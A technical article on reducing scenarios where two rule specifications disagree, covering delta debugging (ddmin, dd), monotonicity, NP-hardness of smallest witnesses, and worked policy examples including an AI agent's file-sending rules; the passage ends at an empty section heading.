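# Shrinking a scenario on which two specifications disagree

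## What it means to shrink a distinguishing scenario

People who write rules for a system often end up with two versions, such as an old policy and its revision, or a policy in plain language and its translation into code. A *specification* is a set of rules that gives a verdict for every *scenario*, which is that an action is permitted, forbidden or required. A scenario is a set of facts, and any fact not in the set counts as false. Two specifications can agree on every case their authors had in mind and still disagree on another. A scenario on which their verdicts differ is a *distinguishing scenario*. Shrinking it means removing facts while the verdicts continue to differ, in the hope that a person can see from the few facts left what the disagreement is about.

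*Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance* (Griesmayer and Morisset, 2013) gives a small example. An organisation sponsored by Austria and France wants to keep Austrians from accessing a document that another Austrian submitted. One policy denies access to Austrians and allows everyone else. Another allows access to French citizens and denies everyone else. Both policies allow a reader who is only French and deny one who is only Austrian. They differ on a reader with both nationalities, whom the first policy denies and the second allows. That scenario has two facts, the reader's two nationalities, and removing either one makes the policies agree.

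Most distinguishing scenarios, when first found, contain far more than is needed to show the disagreement. Miao, Roy and Yang (2019), in *Explaining Wrong Queries Using Small Examples*, consider a database course in which a student's query and the instructor's query return different results on a bibliography of more than five million entries. The whole bibliography is a distinguishing scenario, but giving it to the student would not help much. In their worked example, the instructor wants students who registered for exactly one computer science course, and the student's query finds those who registered for one or more. The test tables hold 11 rows, but three are enough to separate the queries: one for Mary and one for each of two computer science courses she registered for.

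### Two rule sets and eight facts

Suppose an AI agent receives a request to send a file. Rule set A has one rule, which forbids sending the file when the recipient is external and the file contains personal data. Rule set B has two rules. The first forbids the same thing unless the file is encrypted. The second forbids sending the file when the request is urgent and the user has not confirmed it. Each rule set permits anything its rules don't forbid.

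Someone now finds a scenario with eight facts: external, personal data, encrypted, confirmed, urgent, weekday, large file, signed agreement. The recipient is external and the file holds personal data, so A forbids sending. B's first rule would forbid it if the file were not encrypted, and its second rule would forbid it if the user had not confirmed. Neither rule applies, so B permits sending.

The two rule sets disagree because B has an exception for encryption and A does not. The confirmation only keeps B's second rule from applying. Without it, both rule sets would forbid the sending, for different reasons, and the difference over encryption would not show in the verdicts.

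Rules of this shape are in commercial use. *Understanding Cedar policies*, in Amazon's documentation for its AI agent platform, gives an example rule that lets an agent process a refund only when the user is John and the amount is below $500. Rules in the Cedar language permit or forbid actions, and their conditions go in a "when" or "unless" clause, as B's exception for encrypted files would. The platform evaluates each request an agent makes through its gateway before the agent can access a tool. AWS has released an open-source tool that compares two sets of Cedar rules and reports which permissions changed.

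### The disagreement test, direction and validity

A *reducer* is a program that shrinks a distinguishing scenario. It removes some facts, then runs a *disagreement test*, a yes-or-no check of whether the two specifications still differ on the smaller candidate. If they do, the reducer continues from that candidate. Otherwise, it goes back and tries removing something else. In *Notes on Test-Case Reduction* (2019), MacIver draws on his work on the Python testing library Hypothesis. He calls the check an oracle and describes reduction as generally black-box, because the check shows whether a candidate still has the property of interest but gives very little information about why.

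A test that checks only whether two specifications disagree ignores the *direction* of the disagreement, meaning which specification forbids and which permits. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) keeps this information because users care "not only about what changed but also how". Its tool, Margrave, compares two versions of an access-control policy and labels every difference with the old and new verdicts. A denial that becomes a permission is often dangerous, but when a change was meant to publish something, a permission that becomes a denial deserves as much caution. One of the paper's examples adds teaching assistants to a university's grading policy. Margrave finds eight differences, all from "not applicable" to "permit", and four concern external grades, which the addition should not have affected. ACtest,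 the tool in *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (2025), likewise stores the old and new results with each request whose result changed.

A reducer can use the same information. A *pinned test* accepts a candidate only if the two specifications still disagree on it and it preserves the original direction of disagreement, or the rules that decided the original verdicts. In the running example, a test pinned to direction would accept only candidates that A forbids and B permits.

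A bare test also does not check *validity*, meaning whether the candidate could occur and whether it lies within what the specifications were written for. Deletion can make a valid scenario invalid. In the course database, deleting Mary's row while keeping her registrations leaves three registrations that point to a student who does not exist. Miao and colleagues note that most standard database constraints survive any deletion of rows, but references between tables do not, so their algorithms handle those explicitly. Fisler and colleagues met a similar problem before any shrinking, when Margrave reported a student who both received a grade and assigned one in the same request. The policy language allows such requests, but a policy author may know that they will never arise, and Margrave lets the author rule them out with a constraint. *SymCert*, a framework for verified analyses of Cedar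 rules, adds constraints for the same purpose, so that whatever a solver finds corresponds to a well-formed input.

### What a deletion asserts

The usual picture of shrinking comes from debugging. *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) offers the analogy of a plane that crashes shortly after take-off. The plane still crashes when the flight is repeated without the passenger seats, and again without the coffee machine. In the end, only the parts that matter for the crash remain, including the wings, engines, fuel and a test pilot.

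The coffee machine picture is slightly misleading for rules, because deleting a fact makes it false rather than leaving it open, and a rule can require a fact to be false. For example, deleting "confirmed" from the eight-fact scenario means that the user did not confirm, which is one of the two conditions of B's second rule. The table gives the result of each single deletion.

| Fact deleted from the eight | A | B | Still a disagreement? |
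|---|---|---|---|
| external | permits | permits | no |
| personal data | permits | permits | no |
| encrypted | forbids | forbids (first rule) | no |
| confirmed | forbids | forbids (second rule) | no |
| urgent | forbids | permits | yes |
| weekday, large file or signed agreement | forbids | permits | yes |

Deleting "encrypted" or "confirmed" ends the disagreement because it triggers a rule in B. The reducer can remove "confirmed" only after it has removed "urgent". A reducer that deletes one fact at a time until no single deletion preserves the disagreement therefore ends with "external", "personal data" and "encrypted", whatever order it tries the facts in. On those three facts A forbids and B permits, which makes the encryption exception easy to see.

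Deleting several facts at once can replace the original disagreement with a different one. Suppose the reducer deletes the first four facts together and keeps urgent, weekday, large file and signed agreement. A now permits sending, because nothing makes the recipient external or the data personal. B forbids it, because the request is urgent and, with "confirmed" gone, unconfirmed. A and B have swapped verdicts, but a test that checks only whether they disagree still passes. The reducer can then drop the weekday, the large file and the agreement, leaving only "urgent". This is *slippage*, a reduction that ends on a different disagreement from the one it started with. A validity check would not have prevented it, since an urgent, unconfirmed request to send a colleague a harmless file is ordinary. A test that required A and B to keep their original verdicts would have rejected the first step.

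Rules that depend on the absence of a fact are common in real policies. Racket's manual *The Margrave Tool for Policy Analysis* uses an academic conference policy in which a reviewer may read a paper if no conflict of interest between them is recorded. If a reviewer has a conflict and is not assigned to the paper, deleting the conflict turns a denial into a permission. Griesmayer and Morisset treat the same effect as a security problem, an "attribute hiding attack". Under the first of their two policies, an Austrian with a second, French passport gets the document by concealing the Austrian one.

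What a deletion means depends on the rule language. Griesmayer and Morisset use a language that distinguishes a missing value from one that fails to match. In their language, a request with no nationality gets an inconclusive result from both policies, with "allow" and "deny" both possible. The effect of a deletion also depends on the default decision. A and B permit whatever they do not forbid. Cedar, according to AWS's documentation, denies every request that no rule expressly permits, so a deletion there can also cause a denial by removing the basis for a permission.

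### 1-minimal, minimal and smallest

"Minimal" has a weaker and a stronger sense, and neither guarantees the fewest facts. A distinguishing scenario is *1-minimal* if removing any single fact ends the disagreement. It is *minimal* if no proper subset of it distinguishes the specifications, so removing several facts at once also ends the disagreement. It is *smallest* if no distinguishing scenario in the search space has fewer facts. The search space is usually all subsets of the scenario originally found.

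Zeller and Hildebrandt defined these notions for program inputs, and they needed more than one because the stricter ones can take too many tests to check. Eight facts have 2⁸ = 256 subsets, and a reducer that can rely only on the test may have to try nearly all of them to establish that a candidate is the smallest. This is infeasible for an input of a thousand lines. Confirming that a candidate with *n* facts is minimal can take 2ⁿ − 2 tests, one for each subset except the empty set and the candidate itself, whereas confirming that it is 1-minimal takes only *n*. They therefore chose 1-minimality as the practical goal and accepted that removing two or more things together might shrink the case further.

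A scenario can be 1-minimal without being minimal, as an example with three facts shows. One rule set permits every payment. Another forbids paying an invoice unless exactly one of two budgets, travel or equipment, bears the charge. The scenario found contains the facts "invoice", "travel budget" and "equipment budget". The first rule set permits this payment, and the second forbids it because it is charged twice. Deleting either budget leaves exactly one, so both rule sets permit the payment. Deleting "invoice" means the rule no longer applies, so they agree again. The scenario is therefore 1-minimal. But if both budgets are deleted together, the rule sets disagree, because no budget bears the charge. The remaining scenario, "invoice" alone, is minimal and also the smallest on which they disagree, but it loses the original problem of a double charge, which the three-fact scenario preserves.

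In the running example, a minimal distinguishing scenario is not the smallest one. The scenario with external, personal data and encrypted is minimal because A and B agree on every proper subset of it, but the smallest distinguishing scenario is "urgent" alone. Asking a reducer for the fewest facts, without fixing which specification forbids and which permits, therefore means asking for a case that has nothing to do with encryption. Of the 256 subsets of the eight facts, 72 distinguish A from B. In 24 of them A forbids and B permits, as in the scenario that someone found. The opposite disagreement, which includes "urgent" alone, is more common and accounts for the other 48.

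These counts also show that the disagreement test is not *monotone*, meaning that adding facts to a set that passes can make it fail. Here, the set containing only "urgent" passes, but adding "confirmed" makes it fail.

### Why people shrink scenarios

The simplest reason to shrink a scenario is that small cases are easier to read. A person reading the eight-fact scenario has to consider whether the weekday or the file size affects the verdicts, and the three-fact version removes those possibilities. MacIver makes a stronger claim, that a developer who knows a case is reduced also knows that every remaining feature is in some way essential, which helps considerably in locating the fault. He bases this on experience with programs and does not report a measurement. The claim also has a limit, since "confirmed" in the eight-fact scenario is essential in his sense (it cannot be deleted on its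 own) but is not part of the cause.

People also shrink cases to report them. A small case runs faster and, as MacIver points out, is less likely to reveal internal data to whoever receives the report. Zeller and Hildebrandt describe two conflicting demands: a report should be specific enough for an engineer to recreate the failure, and a test case should be as simple as possible, so that it represents the most general context.

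That generality makes duplicates recognisable. In July 1999 the Mozilla browser project's database listed more than 370 open bug reports that nobody had simplified, and the project called for volunteers to simplify them. Zeller and Hildebrandt observe that a simplified report subsumes others that differ from it only in irrelevant details. Shrinking scenarios has the same benefit for specifications, since a hundred scenarios may turn out to show only a handful of disagreements. However, this depends on the reducer preserving the disagreement it was given. If most of the hundred end up showing the disagreement about "urgent" instead, a team will count one disagreement and overlook the one about encryption.

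A crash is a fault in the program, but a disagreement between A and B does not settle which of them is wrong, so somebody has to decide which rule to change. Shrinking the scenario can help them decide. With the three-fact case, a policy owner only has to answer whether the agent may send personal data to an outsider if the file is encrypted. If it may, A needs an exception, and if not, B's exception has to be removed. The case "urgent" raises a different question, whether an urgent request should wait for the user's confirmation, and the answer would change a different rule. Both are real disagreements between A and B, but only the one about encryption explains why they disagreed on the original scenario.

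It remains to ask of any reducer whether its minimal cases make the disagreement understandable to the person who has to act on it, and whether they still show what caused the disagreement in the original scenario. Doing one does not guarantee the other. For example, a policy owner can understand "urgent" at a glance but learn nothing from it about encrypted files.

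## What has been proved about minimal distinguishing scenarios

Proofs about shrinking concern how many tests a reducer needs to reach a minimal case and how hard it is to find the smallest one. Both depend on whether the test is monotone, meaning that a set which passes still passes when facts are added. In *Computing Minimal Sets on Propositional Formulae I*, Marques-Silva and Janota (2014) give "the set has at least K members" as an example of a monotone test and "the set has an odd number of members" as one that is not monotone, because adding one member makes the number even. It follows from the definition, as Rodler (2020) notes in *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm*, that if a monotone test fails on a set, it fails on every subset.

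This greatly reduces the number of tests a reducer needs. If deleting "external" makes the test fail, every later candidate without "external" is a subset of the failed one, so the reducer never has to try deleting that fact again. One pass over *n* facts, with *n* tests, therefore produces a 1-minimal case.

That case is also minimal. If some smaller part of it passed, then by monotonicity that part would still pass with all but one of the missing facts added back. But the result would be the case with a single fact removed, which cannot pass because the case is 1-minimal.

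*Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* defines a scale between the two notions, on which a scenario is *n*-minimal if no removal of up to *n* elements preserves the failure. For a monotone test, a 1-minimal scenario is *n*-minimal for every *n*. For other tests, checking a larger *n* takes more runs. With 20 facts, checking 1-minimality takes 20 runs, 2-minimality 210 and 3-minimality 1,350.

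A monotone test also allows methods faster than a single pass. One is QuickXplain, which repeatedly splits the set in half. Marques-Silva, Janota and Belov show in *Minimal Sets over Monotone Predicates in Boolean Formulae* that the number of tests it needs grows with k + k log(m/k), where m is the number of elements at the start and k is the size of the largest minimal set. For a thousand facts and minimal cases of three, that is about thirty tests, up to a constant factor.

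### Why disagreement is usually not monotone

The disagreement test is not monotone in the running example, where B has exceptions, and it can also fail to be monotone when neither specification has any. Let A forbid an action when fact x holds, and let B forbid it when x or y holds. On {y}, A permits the action and B forbids it, so {y} distinguishes them. On {x, y}, both forbid it, so adding x removes the disagreement.

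Yet both rule sets are monotone, meaning that adding facts never turns a prohibition into a permission. A disagreement between them can still disappear as facts are added, because it requires exactly one of the two to forbid, and a further fact can make the other forbid as well. This is the same problem as in the odd-number example, with prohibitions in place of members.

Debugging tools face the same difficulty. In *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment*, Tao and Xue (2025) list monotonicity among the assumptions of delta debugging, the oldest family of reducers, but say it may not hold in practice. They note that when it does not hold, finding the best possible reduction is NP-complete.

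### When only one specification matters

Suppose A forbids and B permits on a scenario C, and B is monotone, meaning that if it forbids on a scenario, it also forbids on every scenario containing it. Then B permits on every subset of C, since otherwise it would forbid on C. So after each deletion from C, a test for "A forbids, B permits" only has to check whether A still forbids.

If A is monotone too, that question is a monotone test, and one pass of single deletions gives a minimal case. The reducer only tests scenarios below C, where disagreement between A and B is monotone, even though it may well be non-monotone over all scenarios. B never forbids anything below C, so the direction of disagreement cannot flip and does not need to be pinned.

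Miao and colleagues use the same step in their proofs about database queries. A query is monotone if adding rows to the data never removes a row from its result. If a monotone query does not return a row on the full data, it does not return that row on any subset of it, so the search can focus on the other query.

Both conditions matter. In the earlier two-budget example, the permitting rule set is trivially monotone but the forbidding one is not, and single deletions stop before reaching a minimal case.

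### How exceptions break the argument

In the running example A is monotone, but B is not, because of its exceptions for encrypted files and confirmed requests.

Suppose the reducer tries to delete the eight facts in the order external, personal data, encrypted, confirmed, urgent, then the rest. Deleting any one of the first four ends the disagreement, as in the earlier table, so the reducer keeps them all. It then deletes "urgent", followed by the weekday, the large file and the signed agreement, leaving only the first four facts at the end of the pass.

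After "urgent" is deleted, a second pass deletes "confirmed" and leaves the same three facts as before. One pass would have been enough if it had tried "urgent" before "confirmed". A reducer that repeats its passes until it can delete nothing more may need up to n(n + 1)/2 tests, compared with n for a single pass. For eight facts, that is 36 tests instead of 8.

The same dependence occurs in program reduction. *WDD* (2024) gives a common example, in which a statement that defines a variable may have nothing to do with the bug, but a reducer can remove it only after removing every statement that uses the variable. *Toward a Better Understanding of Probabilistic Delta Debugging* (2024) measured how often this matters for ProbDD, which saves time by not retrying earlier deletions. On one benchmark suite, 76 of 6,871 runs (1.1%) ended on a result that was not 1-minimal, and in those runs an average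 of 1.49 more elements could still be removed. Rerunning the reducer until nothing changes mitigates the problem. The rate for policies may be quite different, since rules often have exceptions.

Another remedy is to leave some facts out of the shrinking. Rodler's formulation of the problem allows a *background*, a set of elements that the search keeps fixed while it minimizes the rest. If the background holds every fact that appears in an exception, here "encrypted" and "confirmed", both rule sets are monotone in the remaining six facts. One pass of six tests is then enough, and the direction cannot flip. However, the final case includes "confirmed", which had no part in the original disagreement.

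### The smallest counterexample and the smallest witness

Miao and colleagues study the harder problem of finding the smallest case on which two database queries disagree. Let D be a database that satisfies a set of constraints Γ, and let Q₁ and Q₂ be queries with Q₁(D) ≠ Q₂(D). A *counterexample* is a part D′ ⊆ D that also satisfies Γ and on which Q₁(D′) ≠ Q₂(D′). The *smallest counterexample problem* is to find a counterexample with the fewest rows.

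The *smallest witness problem* starts with an output row t that one query returns on D and the other does not. The goal is to find the smallest part of D on which the queries still differ over t. Miao and colleagues assume that Q₁ is the query that returns t, so their problem fixes both the disputed row and the direction of the disagreement, much as a pinned test does.

They propose to solve the first problem by solving the second for every disputed row and taking the smallest answer, but under their definitions this can miss the smallest counterexample. Suppose Q₁ returns the names in table R, while Q₂ returns the names in R, the names in S, and any name that is in both U and V. Ann is in R and S, and Bob is in U and V. Both queries return Ann and only Q₂ returns Bob, so Bob is the only disputed row, and his smallest witness has two rows. But Ann's row in S is a counterexample on its own,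 because only Q₂ returns her when R is empty. The two-row answer is still better for someone who wants to know why the queries differed on the original data, because the smaller counterexample concerns a row on which they agreed.

### What makes the smallest witness hard to find

The difficulty depends on which operations the queries use. Selection filters rows, projection keeps only some columns and merges any resulting duplicates, join combines matching rows, union pools two results, and difference removes one result from another. "Polynomial" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. "NP-hard" means a polynomial method for the problem would also give one for a large class of problems that have no known polynomial method.

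| Operations in the queries | Queries fixed, data grow | Queries grow too |
|---|---|---|
| selection, join | polynomial | polynomial |
| selection, projection, union | polynomial | polynomial |
| projection, join | polynomial | NP-hard |
| join, union | polynomial | NP-hard |
| join, union, with all unions after the joins | polynomial | polynomial |
| all five, with all differences last | polynomial | NP-hard if they include projection with join, or join with union |
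| projection, join, difference | NP-hard | NP-hard |

When a query uses only selection and join, each output row keeps all its columns, so it comes from exactly one row in each table and the witness can be identified directly from it. A single input row is enough for queries that use only selection, projection and union, because these operators never combine rows.

Projection and join together allow many derivations of the same output row, because projection hides the columns that distinguish them. If a fixed query has k joins, each derivation uses at most k + 1 input rows. An algorithm can list the derivations and take the shortest. The list can grow with the query, so this method becomes impractical for large queries.

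The proof for join and union can be put in terms of rules. Suppose a rule forbids an action only if three conditions all hold: p or q, p or r, and p or s. The smallest set of facts that triggers it is {p}. Finding the smallest set for an arbitrary list of such conditions is the *vertex cover* problem, which is NP-hard. Each fact is a point, each condition is a line between two points, and the task is to choose the fewest points that touch every line. Because the rule is monotone, one pass of deletions still finds a minimal case quickly, but it may not find the smallest one. For example, a pass that starts by deleting p ends with {q, r, s}.

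If all unions come after the joins, the query is a list of separate alternatives, and an algorithm can solve each one and keep the smallest answer. The prohibitions in A and B have this simpler form, apart from B's exceptions. If differences come last, every part of the query before them is monotone. The smallest witness is then a union of minimal witnesses for some of those parts, and for fixed queries an algorithm can try all the combinations in polynomial time.

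The last row of the table is different because the difference operator can appear inside a projection. The second query then returns t if *at least one* item remains after the exceptions, so t is left out only if every item falls under an exception. For example, a rule that forbids sending a file if any recipient lacks clearance has this form.

Miao and colleagues turn this into a proof with two short, fixed queries. They build two tables from a vertex cover problem. One has a row for each point, naming the lines it touches. The other has a row for each line, naming that line and the next, with the last line leading back to the first to form a ring. Q₁ returns t if the table of lines is not empty. Q₂ returns t if, for some line in that table, the row before it in the ring is missing or no remaining point touches it.

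On the full tables, every line meets the condition that keeps the other query from returning t, so only Q₁ returns it. A witness must keep at least one line, or Q₁ returns nothing. To meet the condition, that line needs the row before it, which brings in another line that must meet the same condition, and so on around the ring until the witness includes every line. The remaining points must then touch every line, so finding the smallest witness means solving the vertex cover problem, even though the queries are fixed.

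The example graph in Miao and colleagues' paper has six points and seven lines, and three points are enough to touch every line. Even the smallest witness therefore has 10 of the database's original 13 rows.

In *Finding Smallest Witnesses for Conjunctive Queries*, Hu and Sintos consider preserving all output rows instead of just one. Their queries use selection, projection and join, with each table appearing once. For a single row and a fixed query, the problem is easy because any derivation of the row will do. For all rows, it can be solved in polynomial time only if no two tables that contribute different output columns share a column that projection removes. Otherwise it is NP-hard.

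Their simplest hard query uses one table that records which items belong to which groups and another that lists the groups, and it returns every item that belongs to a listed group. Keeping every item in the result with the fewest rows means choosing the fewest groups that cover all the items. This is hard because witnesses can share rows, so the best choice for one item depends on the others. Some queries outside the easy class allow a polynomial method that stays within a constant factor of the smallest size. For the rest, no polynomial method can guarantee even a logarithmic factor unless P = NP. The result suggests that one small scenario to illustrate a whole batch of disagreements could be much harder to find than a separate one for each, although it does not concern disagreements directly.

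### Machines and processes

The smallest distinguishing scenario is easy to find for some kinds of specification, such as deterministic finite automata. An automaton of this kind reads a sequence of symbols, called a word, moves between a finite number of states, and accepts or rejects the word at the end. Suppose one policy locks an account after three failed logins in a row and another locks it after four. Each policy can be written as such an automaton, and the shortest word that distinguishes them is three failed logins.

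*An introduction to finite automata and their connection to logic* (2010) compares two ways of finding words that distinguish two states. The naive way tries every word up to the square of the number of states in length, which is around 2⁴⁰⁰ words for 20 states and two symbols. The better way works backwards, starting with the empty word, which separates accepting states from rejecting ones. A one-symbol word separates two states if that symbol leads them to states already separated, and each further round makes the words one symbol longer.

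*Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (2025) shows why this process stops early. If a round separates no new states, no later round will either. The first split gives two groups, each later round that separates more states adds at least one, and *n* states cannot form more than *n* groups. So if any word separates two states, some word of at most n − 2 symbols separates them. For two automata with m and n states, *Remarks on Separating Words* (2011) gives a bound of m + n − 2, or 18 symbols for two automata with ten states each.

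This method uses the machines' states, which a black-box reducer cannot access. It also searches all words, not just parts of one already found, so the shortest word may show a different disagreement from the one that prompted the search.

The results are different when a process can respond to the same action in more than one way. Martens and Groote (2023), in *Computing minimal distinguishing Hennessy-Milner formulas is NP-hard, but variants are tractable*, compare states of such processes. They call two states equivalent if each can match every step of the other and the states they reach are also equivalent. A Hennessy-Milner formula describes what a state can do, using "can do action a and then satisfy φ", "not" and "and". If two states are not equivalent, some formula is true of one and false of the other, and that formula is the explanation of the difference.

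Martens and Groote prove that finding the smallest formula that distinguishes two states is NP-hard. Their proof encodes a list of logical clauses, which must all be true at once, as a pair of states. A sequence of actions assigns true or false to each variable and ends with an action called "false". The first state can always perform the whole sequence. The second can perform it only if the assignment violates some clause, because its first step selects a clause to check. The sequence therefore distinguishes the states exactly when the assignment makes every clause true. The same construction shows that deciding whether a short distinguishing sequence exists is NP-complete.

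They also show that a formula that cannot be simplified is not always the smallest. Suppose one state can do a twice in a row and can also do b, while the other can do a only once and cannot do b. The formula "can do a, then a" tells them apart, but replacing any part of it with "true" makes it fail to do so. The formula "can do b" also tells them apart and is shorter. The first formula corresponds to a minimal scenario and the second to the smallest.

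Martens and Groote give polynomial-time algorithms that minimize a formula's depth, the largest number of actions nested inside one another, and then minimize the nesting of negations among formulas of that depth. As with automata, depth is easy to minimize because the minimum equals the round in which the two states first separate. Size is harder to minimize because a formula may have to rule out many alternative responses at once. For some processes, even the smallest formula is exponentially large if repeated parts are written out in full.

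### Many minimal cases

A reducer returns one minimal case, but there may be others. The course database of Miao and colleagues has four smallest counterexamples. One is Mary with her two computer science courses, and the other three are Jesse with any two of his three. *Algorithms for Finding Dispensable Variables* (Janota, Marques-Silva and Grigore, 2009) gives a simpler example, the formula "a or b", which has two minimal solutions, a alone and b alone.

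The number of minimal distinguishing scenarios can grow exponentially with the size of the original scenario. Suppose one rule set blocks a login when at least ten of twenty warning signs are present, and another permits every login. Both are monotone. If the original scenario has all twenty signs, each of the 184,756 ways to choose ten of them is a minimal distinguishing scenario. All have the same size, so asking for the smallest does not narrow the choice. A single pass that tries deleting each sign in turn removes the first ten on the list and keeps the last ten, and a different order can give a different result.

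Delta debugging traditionally assumes that this situation does not arise. Besides monotonicity, Tao and Xue list *unambiguity*, which requires that if two sets pass the test, the facts they have in common pass it too. There can then be only one minimal case, since two different ones would share a smaller set that also passes. The warning signs violate this assumption, and so does the running example, whose two minimal cases share no facts. Pinning the direction leaves only the minimal case about encryption in the running example, but it would not help with the warning signs, where all 184,756 cases have the same direction.

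The proofs are about size, measured in facts, rows or nested actions, and cannot establish whether a reader will understand the case the reducer returns. By these measures, any two cases with the same count are equally good. Someone who sees a case with ten warning signs could reasonably conclude that only those ten matter, when the rule treats all twenty alike, even though the case is correct and no smaller one exists. Martens and Groote describe their formulas as "much smaller and more pleasant to use" than those of an earlier method. Their prototype can support the claim about size, but the claim that the formulas are more pleasant to use needs evidence from users.

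## Delta debugging and its test results

Delta debugging is the oldest family of reducers. The textbook chapter *Delta Debugging* traces it to Zeller's 1999 paper "Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?" and says that almost every later reducer builds on it. Zeller's method searched the changes between two versions of a program for those that caused a failure. In *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input* (2000), Hildebrandt and Zeller searched a program's input instead. Their algorithm, ddmin, needs only a list of things to delete and a test to run on what remains, so it works on facts as well as on lines of text.

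### How ddmin works

Applied to a distinguishing scenario, ddmin goes through these steps:

1. Split the scenario into *n* parts of about equal size, starting with n = 2.
2. Test each part on its own. If the specifications disagree on one, keep only that part and start again with n = 2.
3. If no part passes, test each *complement*, which is the scenario without one of the parts. If a complement passes, continue from it with n − 1 parts, so that the parts stay the same size.
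4. If no complement passes either, double n, up to one part per fact, and return to step 2.
5. Stop when every part is a single fact and no test passes.

The stopping rule guarantees a 1-minimal result. When each part contains one fact, the complements are exactly the scenarios with one fact deleted, and ddmin stops only after testing all of them and finding no disagreement.

Because it tests parts on their own, ddmin can also get past a scenario where single deletions get stuck. In the earlier example of an invoice charged to two budgets, ddmin soon tests "invoice" alone, which passes, so it drops the double charge.

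For *n* facts, ddmin needs at most n² + 3n tests. Hildebrandt and Zeller's worst case has two phases. In the first, no test passes until every part is a single fact, which takes up to 4n tests. In the second, only the last complement in each round passes, so each round removes one fact, and this takes another n² − n tests. For eight facts the bound is 88 tests, while repeated sweeps of single deletions can need 36. In the best case, one fact causes the disagreement and every scenario containing it passes. Then ddmin works like a binary search and needs at most 2 log₂ n tests, which is 6 for eight facts and about 20 for a thousand. ddmin saves time only if it can remove large blocks of facts at once.

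### The eight facts, step by step

The table shows ddmin on the running example, with the facts in the order external, personal data, encrypted, confirmed, urgent, weekday, large file, signed agreement. The test checks only whether A and B disagree. The program stores each result so that it never runs the same test twice.

| Test | Parts | Facts kept | A | B | Still a disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
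| 1 | 2 | external, personal data, encrypted, confirmed | forbids | permits | yes |
| 2 | 2 | external, personal data | forbids | forbids | no |
| 3 | 2 | encrypted, confirmed | permits | permits | no |
| 4–7 | 4 | each of these four facts alone | permits | permits | no |
| 8 | 4 | personal data, encrypted, confirmed | permits | permits | no |
| 9 | 4 | external, encrypted, confirmed | permits | permits | no |
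| 10 | 4 | external, personal data, confirmed | forbids | forbids | no |
| 11 | 4 | external, personal data, encrypted | forbids | permits | yes |
| 12 | 3 | personal data, encrypted | permits | permits | no |
| 13 | 3 | external, encrypted | permits | permits | no |

Test 1 removes four facts at once and test 11 removes "confirmed". The last two tests, together with the stored result of test 2, show that deleting any one of the remaining three facts ends the disagreement. Six of ddmin's candidates are repeats, so it would have run 19 tests without stored results.

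ddmin's 13 tests are barely fewer than the 15 that repeated passes of single deletions take from the same starting point. The result also depends on which half ddmin tests first, since the other half, with "urgent" but not "confirmed", would have passed too.

### Narrowing the gap between agreement and disagreement

ddmin discards every candidate on which the specifications agree. A sibling algorithm, dd, uses those candidates as well. It keeps two scenarios, one inside the other. The specifications agree on the inner one, which is empty at the start, and disagree on the outer one, which starts as the full scenario. Each test concerns a scenario between the two. If the specifications agree on it, it becomes the new inner scenario, and if they disagree, it becomes the new outer one. The result is a pair of scenarios with a 1-minimal difference.

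Zeller, in *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, proves that when every test gives a definite answer, the difference shrinks to a single element in at most log₂ n tests. On the eight facts, that means three tests:

- A and B disagree on external, personal data, encrypted and confirmed, so these four facts become the outer scenario.
- They agree on external and personal data, which both forbid, so these two become the inner scenario.
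- Adding "encrypted" to the inner scenario brings the disagreement back.

The pair is now {external, personal data} and {external, personal data, encrypted}, which differ only in encryption. The inner scenario is a *near miss*, a scenario on which the specifications agree and which differs slightly from a distinguishing scenario. From it, the policy owner can see that both rule sets forbid sending the file unencrypted.

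If dd tests {encrypted, confirmed} second instead, it reaches a different answer. Both rule sets permit sending, so this becomes the inner scenario. They still agree when dd adds "external", which leaves "personal data" as the only difference. This answer is also correct, since the disagreement disappears when the file contains no personal data, but it draws attention to a condition that A and B share.

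dd can need far fewer tests than ddmin. On an input that crashed flex, a program that generates text scanners, ddmin needed between 34,450 and 37,454 tests, depending on the starting file, while dd needed between 23 and 51. But dd left about 7,800 characters in both members of the pair, a common context that simplification removes. As Zeller points out, a programmer has to keep this context in mind.

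Tests without a definite result slow dd down. In Zeller's experiments, these included tests that crashed in a different place from the original crash. In one run on the text formatter nroff, 390 of the 473 tests had no definite result, and the final difference was still 17 characters long. For specifications, a validity check or a pinned test could also slow dd down by leaving some candidates undecided.

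### The original case studies

The best-known case study began with a user's report that the Mozilla browser crashed when printing. The user described opening a search page, choosing to print to a file, setting two margins to .50, printing, and then repeating all of these steps. Zeller recorded the session, and ddmin reduced its 95 user actions to three in 82 test runs, which took 21 minutes. The remaining actions were opening the print dialog with a keyboard shortcut, pressing the mouse button on "Print" and releasing it. The crash did not depend on the margins or the print-to-file option.

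The web page had 896 lines. ddmin reduced it in 57 tests to one line, which creates a selection list, and a further run over the characters of that line left only the bare SELECT tag. Zeller and Hildebrandt report that reducing the actions and the lines took a total of 139 test runs and 35 minutes on a 500 MHz PC. The original page had several SELECT tags, and ddmin returned one of them.

Hildebrandt and Zeller shrank a C program that crashed the GCC compiler, treating each of its 755 characters as a separate element. Two tests reduced the program to 188 characters, and 731 more reduced it to 77. Most of the later tests were wasted on text that was no longer valid C. When Zeller ran dd on the same program, it took 59 tests to find a two-character difference, the assignment to a variable called *i*, without which the crash disappeared.

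GCC has 31 options that influence optimization, and switching them all on prevented the crash. Zeller reversed the test, so that a set of options passed if it *prevented* the crash. He found one responsible option in seven tests, removed it, and found a second in another seven. The remaining 29 options did not prevent the crash. A reducer for specifications could use the same reversal to find facts that end a disagreement when added, such as "confirmed" in a scenario that already contains "urgent".

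The last stretch of a reduction can be very slow. ddmin cut one flex input from a million characters to 2,122 in 494 tests, but then needed more than 10,000 tests to remove one more character. *Test-case Reducers Are Underappreciated Debugging Tools* describes a milder case, a 78-line C program whose output differs between two configurations. A simple reducer that tries each line once cut it to 54 lines in under ten seconds. Restarting from the first line after every successful removal took almost ten times as long and removed three more lines.

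In their 2025 retrospective on delta debugging, Zeller and Hildebrandt name reducing program inputs as the technique's most popular application. Most benchmarks of the newer variants also use programs or other structured files.

### Using the structure of the input

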